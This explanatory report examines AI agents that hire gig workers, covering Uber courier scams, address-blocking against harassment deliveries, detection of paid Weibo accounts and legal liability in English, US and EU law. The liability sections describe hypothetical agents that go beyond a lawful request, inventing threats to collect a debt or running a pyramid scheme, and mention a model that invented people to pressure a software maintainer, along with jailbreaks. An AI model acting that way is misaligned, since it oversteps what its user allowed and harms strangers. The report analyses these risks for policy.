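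A customer can lie about a task's purpose, but a stated purpose gives the worker something to compare with what they find. If the order says "birthday present" and a frightened woman hands over a taped cereal box while someone coaches her by phone, the worker has a specific reason to stop. If the task is entirely on a screen, the worker may never see anything that contradicts the lie.

AI use is poorly disclosed, as RentAHuman's unreliable "human" labels showed. Even an accurate label would not indicate whether an order is harmful, because most orders from agents are harmless. Telling the worker whether a person has read and approved this particular order would probably help more. If nobody has, a strange detail may be a software mistake, and the worker would know to ask for a human before going ahead.

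### Uber's alert for parcel scams

In March 2023 an elderly couple in Micco, Florida, handed an Uber driver a package of money to deliver to a caller who had told them a relative was in trouble. Uber had just switched on a system for spotting such trips. During the delivery, someone phoned the driver and told him to stop the delivery and go straight to the nearest police station, and the couple got their money back (FOX 35 Orlando, *‘It’s sickening’: Florida seniors saved from money-stealing scam thanks to new technology*; Hodges, 2023, *Micco couple saved from “grandparents scam” by Uber Global Security*).

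Uber won't reveal its formula, but told FOX 35 Orlando that it considers how the customer requested the trip, where it is going and whether it carries a package or a passenger. The company recognised the pattern without the driver having to notice anything, and he could act on it because he still had the money.

That is one success, but Uber does not appear to have published how many scams the system catches or misses, or how many legitimate parcels it sends to the police. The scams have continued, and in January 2026 the sheriff's office in St. Johns County, Florida, was investigating a rising number of them, according to News4JAX's *Scammers using rideshare drivers to steal thousands from victims* (2026).

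A month later, in the county next to Micco's, an Uber driver delivered $6,000 from an 85-year-old man to an address in Daytona Beach (ClickOrlando, *85-year-old scammed out of thousands in Uber driver scheme, Volusia sheriff says*, 2026). The scammer called again the next day to ask for more. Detectives prepared a fake package, which went to the same address, and police arrested two men. The case suggests that Uber's alert can miss a typical trip, though it may still stop many others. It also shows that a quick report from the victim can lead to arrests when the organiser uses the same drop-off twice.

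Other measures come too late for the worker. *Uber and authorities are probing hoax calls* (Scolforo, 2024) reports that after the Ohio driver's death, Uber banned the account that had sent her to the house. Uber accounts sold for about $5 in 2019, so a ban alone costs a scammer little.

### Asking the recipient

A confirmation code is a number that the app sends to a delivery's intended recipient. The driver cannot complete the order until the recipient reads it out. Uber offers these codes for parcels in India, along with live tracking for the sender and the recipient.

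The code shows that a parcel reached whoever the customer named, so it protects well against theft or a wrong address. It does nothing against a courier scam, because the scammer or an accomplice is the recipient and will supply the code. It is also weak against harassment. Someone sending pizzas to a judge could put their own phone number on the order, and the courier would ask the judge for a code the judge never received. The judge could refuse the food, but would already know that somebody has the address.

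To prevent this, the app has to get the recipient's consent before anyone sets off, using contact details that did not come from the customer. For instance, it could message the account that normally orders to that address. This would make surprise gifts less of a surprise, and it wouldn't work for a household that has never used the app.

The victim of a courier scam is at the pickup address. Asking them to consent to the pickup would not be enough, because the caller has already persuaded them to hand over the money and would tell them to accept. A message to that address could instead explain that the driver works for whoever books and knows nothing about the parcel, and that courts and banks do not send drivers to collect cash. Some victims would ignore the message, but it would also give the driver some protection from a victim who mistakes them for one of the criminals.

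A simpler measure is to let residents block their address, so that a company refuses any order to their home that they did not place themselves. The company has to check that the person lives there, or a harasser could block someone else's grocery deliveries. A judge would also have to register with each company separately, because a shared list carries risks.

Limits on repeated orders work badly when the harasser is patient. Judge Childs received seven pizzas over several months, so a limit of three a week would never have applied. A better rule would be for a company to stop accepting strangers' orders to an address once a resident has refused a delivery there, until the resident lifts the ban. Each company could then deliver at most one unwanted order. A harasser with ten companies to choose from could still send ten orders, but could not keep going for a year.

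The app companies do not seem to have published any results on how well codes, consent or blocked addresses prevent harassment, so the case for them is based only on reasoning.

### Finding paid accounts on Weibo

Research on Weibo, the Chinese social network, suggests that target sites can detect some of the likes and follows that customers pay real people for. Mehta and Deshkumar are more pessimistic. They argue that this engagement is "definitionally indistinguishable from organic activity", which would make it impossible to detect.

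*Man vs. Machine* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) used the public records of Zhubajie and Sandaha to identify 34,505 Weibo accounts that had done paid manipulation. Weibo had already blocked 5,558 of them, or 16 percent. The profiles of the others looked ordinary, and more than three-quarters had been active for at least a year, but they tended to post in bursts and got few comments. Two-thirds of them had exchanged comments with at most one other user.

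Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on 35 features of this kind. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It was right about 95 percent of the time on an even mix of worker accounts and normal ones, and about 99 percent of the time for "professional" accounts, which had done more than 100 tasks each. Professionals were 8.9 percent of the worker accounts but did 90 percent of the work, so a site could remove most of the manipulation by finding them.

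Like harmful job posts, though, paid accounts are rare on a real site. At a strict setting, the classifier missed 8 percent of professionals and wrongly flagged just under 0.1 percent of normal users. Weibo had more than 500 million users, so running the classifier on the whole site could flag nearly half a million innocent accounts, compared with the roughly 2,600 professionals in the data. The flags would therefore need human review.

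### What happened when workers adapted

Wang and colleagues also simulated workers who change their behaviour to look normal. In the worst case, each worker knows exactly how the detector works and changes the features that best help them evade it. Changing one feature then let 20 to 50 percent of workers escape detection, depending on the classifier, and changing five let 99 percent escape.

Real workers would know much less. When they could only see how their own accounts differed from normal ones, they had to change many more features to escape detection. Wang and colleagues conclude that such attacks are "significantly less effective". The attacks do take more effort, but with 15 changes, up to 98 percent of workers still escaped the weakest classifier, though fewer escaped the random forest.

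The detector worked better when the site retrained it. In one simulation, a marketplace made all its workers' posts look normal in their timing and in the software that sent them. After the site retrained its random forest detector on the new behaviour, the share of workers it missed rose only from 3.4 to 4.2 percent. A marketplace could do more damage by adding innocent users to its public list of workers, because a detector trained on that list would learn to flag ordinary people.

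All of this was simulated, and no worker on Weibo tried to evade the detector. The accuracy figures may also no longer hold, because the detectors relied partly on how little the workers talked to other users, and a language model can now generate that conversation for almost nothing.

### What removal figures can show

Large sites publish totals of the fake reviews and accounts they remove. These totals can be enormous, but they don't show what share of the fakes a site catches. A site that removed ten million fake reviews caught 91 percent of the fakes if there were 11 million in all, and 16 percent if there were 62 million. A rise from one year to the next could mean better detection or more fakes. According to TechYes, Uber had banned roughly 15,000 passenger accounts over fake or inappropriate names by 2024, and that total has the same limitations.

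To measure how well a site catches fakes, someone has to know how many there were to begin with. The 16 percent that Weibo had blocked is informative because the list of workers came from the marketplaces, not Weibo. Lee and colleagues knew which Twitter followers were fake because they had bought them. Twitter had suspended only 24.6 percent of them after two months, so Lee and colleagues judged its security inadequate. Both figures are more than a decade old and are weak evidence of how the companies perform now.

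A site could use the same method to get a current figure. Wang and colleagues note that a site can join a marketplace as a customer, offer tasks and see which accounts carry them out. It could then leave those accounts alone for a few weeks, count how many its ordinary systems catch, and publish the share. It should also publish how long the removals took. On Amazon, the gain from bought reviews began to fade after about two weeks, so a site that removes them after two months lets the seller keep most of the benefit.

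### Which check can act in time

| | Worker | Recipient | Target site |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | The order, the place and the people there | Whether they expected anything, and who might wish them harm | The account's history and what other accounts are doing |
| When they can act | Before or during the job | Before dispatch if the app asks, otherwise at the door | When a post arrives, or weeks later |
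| What they miss | A purpose that shows up only afterwards | Anything that never reaches them | Anything that happens off the site |
| Does it depend on a human customer? | Partly | No | No, but it may depend on human workers |

Some of the clues workers use come from dealing with a human customer. The driver KDHL interviewed was suspicious partly because the customer would not use the app's calling feature, but an agent with a synthetic voice could take the call. Other clues, such as a very high fee or a frightened person at the door, would be the same whoever placed the order.

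A recipient, such as a judge who is sent a pizza, knows they did not order it whether the customer was a person or an agent. Target sites examine the account that posts, not the customer who paid for the post, so an agent that hires people should be no harder to detect than a human organiser who hires the same people. But if the agent runs the accounts itself, a detector trained on paid workers may rely on behaviour that the agent does not show.

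Timing matters most when the harm is physical, because a site can delete a fake review later and undo part of the damage, but nobody can undo a visit to somebody's home. Covert surveillance is the hardest harm for workers, recipients and target sites to catch. If a customer pays someone to photograph a house from the street, the resident receives nothing and no website receives a post, so only the worker could raise the alarm, and the worker thinks the photo will help sell the house.

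## Who is responsible in law

Once a driver has been to somebody's door, the law is the main control left. It applies after the event, but the prospect of prison or a large bill can make people more careful beforehand.

Suppose an AI agent hires a driver through a gig marketplace to collect a package from an elderly man. The package contains $12,000, which the man is handing over because a caller has threatened him. The driver does not know about the threats. In one version, the agent's user planned the fraud and told the agent to carry it out. In the other, the user owns a small firm and asked the agent to recover an unpaid bill, and the agent came up with the threats itself.

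### The driver

A serious crime normally requires both an act and a mental element such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. The driver moved the money but lacked the mental element, so under the doctrine of innocent agency, whoever used the driver is criminally responsible.

Krook, whose paper mostly applies English law, illustrates this with *Saunders and Archer*, a case from the 1570s. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not. A mistaken belief can also protect someone. In *R v Cogan and Leak* (1976), a husband led a friend to believe that his wife consented to sex when she did not. A jury convicted the friend, but the appeal court quashed his conviction and upheld the husband's. Krook incorrectly writes that the friend was never charged.

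A driver who has doubts is at greater legal risk. Krook notes that a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately asks no questions may have the necessary mental element. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Finding a phone call strange, as the Lyft driver near Miami did, would probably not be enough. Britain's money-laundering law is stricter, because suspicion can suffice. A driver in Britain who suspected that the box held stolen cash and delivered it anyway could be committing an offence.

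Krook also points out that if nobody can identify the user, the driver may be the only person the police can find. The police would then have a strong incentive to look for a way to hold the driver responsible.

### The user who planned the fraud

In the first version of the story, the user intended the fraud and is guilty of it, even though software made the calls and a stranger collected the money. Krook adds that the user's chat logs could serve as evidence.

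Conspiracy law adds little if the user worked alone. It requires an agreement between at least two people, but the agent is not a person, and the driver agreed only to move a package. If two people planned the fraud together, they could be guilty of conspiracy even if the driver never arrived.

Since the Serious Crime Act 2007 took effect, intentionally assisting a crime can be an offence in English law even if nobody goes on to commit it. Krook says that people who help with a planned crime generally escape liability if it does not go ahead, unless they encouraged it, but that describes the older common law.

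If the driver's fee goes unpaid, the claim would normally be against the account holder, even when an agent did the hiring. Nearly every US state has adopted a model law under which a person's software can make a binding contract even if nobody reviewed it. JURIST argues that the law is unclear about whom the driver can sue, because an agent cannot be a party to a contract, but under the model law the agent does not have to be a party for the contract to bind the person using it.

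### When the agent had the idea

Krook's paper centres on the second version. In this version the agent used the driver, but an agent is not a legal person and, in law, cannot have a guilty mind. The agent's user intended only to collect a debt, and the developer did not intend any crime. Krook concludes that a crime can occur for which nobody is responsible.

Krook's introduction sets out three scenarios:

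- An agent exceeds a lawful request. Told to make lots of money, it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people on Fiverr to run the physical side.
- The user is unknown, perhaps because they used a shell company or an open model that needs no account.
- A user instructs a team of agents, which instruct other agents and eventually hire people, so the user is many steps away from the act.

The body of the paper adds a user who sets out to commit a crime and a group of users who each contribute something.

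| Scenario | Is the user liable? | The developer? | The worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent exceeds a lawful request | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| User intends a crime | Yes | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
| User is unknown | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
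| Team of agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts the AI agent as a fourth party, which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in only one, may be liable depending on the facts in ten, and is not liable in nine. This count makes the gap look larger than it is, because five of the nine concern the AI agent, which Krook does not think the law should punish anyway. It also treats each party who is not liable as a gap, even when another party is liable.

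A user who orders a crime and hides their identity is still guilty of it, like the unidentified scammers in the Ohio case. Police need better records to find that user, and a new offence would not help them do so.

That leaves agents that go beyond a lawful request, alone or in teams, and hire people who know nothing.

### Testing the gap against existing law

Some users in that position would be reckless. In English law, a person is reckless if they know of a risk and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances they know about, to take it. A firm's owner might well be reckless if their agent had already threatened two customers and they then gave it a payment card and more debts to collect. But recklessness is enough only for certain crimes, such as criminal damage and some assaults. Fraud requires dishonesty and an intention to gain or to cause a loss, so a reckless owner would not be guilty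 of the fraud itself.

On one point the gap is wider than Krook describes. Krook says, citing a 1985 case, that a user who asks for one crime can be liable for a larger one of the same kind if they foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer that the user intended to help or encourage the larger crime.

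The user's legal position also changes once they learn what the agent has done. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire by accident and then done nothing about it. A court could reason similarly about a user who found the threats in the agent's log and let the pickup go ahead. Keeping the $12,000 after learning where it came from could also be a crime. In Krook's example, the user discovers the pyramid scheme while it is still running, so they can't claim ignorance of anything they let it do after that.

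Civil negligence covers more, because the elderly man would not have to prove that anybody intended a crime. Courts generally require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not every step that led to it. Krook doubts that users can foresee what an agent will do. Still, it might be foreseeable that an agent sending payment demands without supervision would bully someone, even if nobody could have predicted the driver's involvement.

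If the user is a company, Krook relies on the traditional English rule that a company can be guilty only through its most senior people. Since 2023, a British company can also be guilty of an economic crime that a senior manager commits within their authority. US federal law can hold a company responsible for crimes its employees commit at work, and eBay paid a criminal penalty over what its security staff did. All of these rules require a guilty human, so none makes the company guilty when the crime was the agent's idea.

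The best reply to Krook is that criminal law has always left some serious harm unpunished. Many fatal accidents lead to compensation but no conviction. Krook says there is no deterrent without liability, but a civil judgment is a form of liability and deters firms that have money to lose. It does much less to deter a user with no assets, and compensation paid years later is a poor remedy for a driver's death.

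### Krook's proposals for users and workers

Krook proposes holding users and workers responsible if they act intentionally or recklessly. For risks that are common knowledge, they would face strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards could become a separate offence, though Krook accepts that this might cover people who do so for research.

One model for holding users liable is Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal pay for the harm it does. The user would be the keeper, and an agent with known criminal tendencies or no safeguards would be the dangerous species. Krook concedes that foreseeability would probably become an issue again, since an agent may misbehave for the first time. Because the Act deals with compensation, copying it would help the elderly man but would not make anyone criminally liable.

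Strict liability for workers is a much worse idea. The driver has less information than anyone else in the chain and often only minutes to decide. Under strict liability, Lo-Letha Hall could have committed an offence by turning up at the house in Ohio. It would also discourage reporting, because a driver who discovered the cash halfway through the job and called the police might be confessing to a crime. Krook suggests a milder duty to take reasonable care with an agent's orders. This could work if it covered only plain warning signs, such as a stranger asking to move a huge sum through the worker's account.

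Krook is sceptical of requiring a person to approve what agents do, because agents make too many decisions for a person to review. That is true of clicks and emails, but agents hire people less often. An owner could approve every order that sends a stranger to somebody's home without slowing the agent much, and would then know enough to be responsible for the order.

### The developer

Krook thinks a developer might be criminally negligent if it foresaw that people would use its product for a crime and built no safeguards, but notes that courts are reluctant to punish a failure to act. In a civil case, the developer could argue that it followed accepted professional practice, or that a user's jailbreak (a trick for getting round the safeguards) broke the chain of causation. Krook would accept the jailbreak argument only if the jailbreak was sophisticated. That argument would not help the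 developer if the agent came up with the harmful task itself, because no user would have jailbroken it.

The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have both published accounts of a model that invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer. These accounts will make it harder for developers to claim that they could not have foreseen an agent deceiving a stranger to finish a task. Unfortunately, this also gives companies a reason to publish fewer of them.

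Under a California law in force since 1 January 2026, defendants in civil cases cannot use the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the system, so it covers an AI agent's user as well as its developer.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, reports no known case of a defendant succeeding with that defence. It cites an attempt by Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline lost and had to pay a passenger $812.02.

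Industry groups objected that the bill might keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The enacted text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly allows defendants to present all three. A plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. The firm's owner therefore could not argue in a Californian court that the AI did it, but could argue that nobody could have foreseen the threats. The law does not affect criminal charges.

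An EU directive on defective products goes further, making manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defect even without proof of carelessness. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, but not purely financial loss. A family could use it if a driver died because of a defective agent, but the elderly man could not use it to recover his $12,000.

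### The marketplace under US law

In the United States, a marketplace's first defence is Section 230, the immunity that defeated Matthew Herrick's claims against Grindr. The customer wrote the order, so a claim that the marketplace should have screened it or taken it down would probably fail.

The immunity does not apply to federal criminal law or to content that the marketplace helped to create, and it does not cover every claim about a company's own conduct. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman sued the owner of a networking site for models, alleging that it knew two men were using the site to find victims and had not warned her. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because she was not asking the site to remove anything. A marketplace that knew scammers were using its drivers and did not warn them could face a similar claim.

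In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the same court let a city forbid rental sites from processing bookings for unlicensed homes. The rule applied to bookings and did not require the sites to monitor their listings. Gig marketplaces also process payments, and some choose the worker, so lawmakers could regulate those steps too.

Losing the immunity does not mean losing the case. The claimant must still show negligence, which US courts sometimes assess with a formula from 1947. A defendant is negligent if

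B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm without it and L the size of the loss. (Krook gives the same letters but compares the risk with the benefits of AI.) If one parcel pickup in 10,000 is a $12,000 scam, P × L is $1.20 per order. Two minutes of human review at $20 an hour costs about $0.67, so it would be worthwhile only if it stopped more than 55 percent of the scams, which is unlikely when the orders look ordinary. A text message warning the person at the pickup address might cost a cent. It would be worthwhile if it stopped one scam in 100, even before counting any danger to the driver.

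### The US rule on fake reviews

Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned businesses from writing, buying or selling reviews that they knew or should have known were fake, including AI-generated ones. It also bans buying or selling fake followers and views for commercial purposes. A court can impose a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. A website does not break the rule merely by hosting other people's reviews.

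A user who asked an agent for better ratings and ignored how it got them might meet the rule's "should have known" standard. The rule is less clear about a marketplace where customers order reviews from workers, because the marketplace can argue that the workers are the sellers.

Enforcement began slowly. In December 2025, 14 months after the rule took effect, the FTC announced warning letters, which carried no penalty, to ten companies. Regulators had already brought cases under older laws. In 2022, the FTC and six states sued Roomster, a room-rental site, and a man who had sold it fake app reviews. Both later settled.

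The FTC has been less willing to pursue the makers of AI tools. In 2024 it issued an order against Rytr, a writing assistant that could produce detailed fake reviews, but it set the order aside in December 2025.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU exempts marketplaces from liability on stricter terms. The Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the European Union, exempts a company from liability for content it stores for users if the company does not know the content is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. For damages claims, the company also loses the exemption if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A marketplace that hosted a parcel order with ordinary wording would stay protected until somebody reported the order.

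The Act does not require general monitoring, but a company that looks for illegal content in good faith does not lose its protection for doing so. Marketplaces therefore cannot cite that risk as a reason not to screen orders. The protection is less certain for ride apps, since the EU's top court ruled in 2017 that Uber provided a transport service and not just an online service connecting people.

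The Act also requires some marketplaces to identify traders. *The Digital Services Act*, a guide by Ireland's consumer regulator, the CCPC, lists what these marketplaces must collect: contact details, a copy of an identity document, payment account details, any trade-register number and a promise to offer only lawful goods and services. But these checks apply to people who sell to consumers, and on a gig marketplace that is usually the worker. The person who ordered the pickup can remain anonymous, so the law has the same imbalance as the marketplaces' own checks.

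Authorities can order a marketplace to hand over information about a user, but only information that it already collects to provide the service.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive deals with the driver's employment. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026, but only four did so on time (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by the day before the deadline (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The fourth is probably Lithuania, which appears with those three in the keywords of *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

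The directive presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The presumption does not apply in criminal proceedings unless a country extends it, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. JURIST argues that an agent's very precise instructions strengthen the case for employment. However, the directive concerns the relationship between worker and platform, and on a site like RentAHuman the instructions come from the customer.

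It may help most here by protecting drivers who refuse a job. Simet and Bacciarelli write that only a human will be able to suspend or dismiss a worker. They cite Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, where drivers said they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

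Platforms must also take steps to prevent violence and harassment and give workers a way to report them, according to EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency. This duty covers only "platform workers", which in the directive means people in an employment relationship. The directive's rules on algorithms still apply to a self-employed driver, but this duty does not.

### A small marketplace that pays in cryptocurrency

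Most of the Digital Services Act's extra duties do not apply to small firms. *Exclusion of micro and small enterprises*, from Bulgaria's communications regulator (CRC), defines these as firms with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. RentAHuman, with a team of three, almost certainly qualifies for the exemption. It handles its main payments through cards and banks, according to JURIST, while its rival Human Pages pays in cryptocurrency by default.

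| Rule | Would it reach a small marketplace paying in cryptocurrency? |
|---|---|
| Digital Services Act: handling reports of illegal content, responding to official orders, reporting suspected threats to life | Yes, if it targets EU countries or has many users there |
| Digital Services Act: identifying traders, internal complaints system | No |
| Platform Work Directive | Only if it organises the work, uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them, and has a contract with them |
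| California's ban on blaming the AI | Yes, for harm from AI that it developed, modified or used |
| US rule on fake reviews | Yes, if it buys or sells them itself |
| US sanctions | Yes, if it is a US company, whatever its size |
| Rules for cryptocurrency businesses | Probably, if it holds or transfers customers' money |

The last row may matter most for finding a dishonest customer. The EU requires firms that hold or transfer cryptocurrency for clients to obtain a licence and verify their clients' identities. US money transmission rules can also apply, though they exempt some businesses that handle payments only as part of another service. A marketplace that holds payments in escrow may therefore have to check customers' identities. It can probably avoid this duty by letting customers pay workers directly from private wallets, but then it cannot protect the workers' pay.
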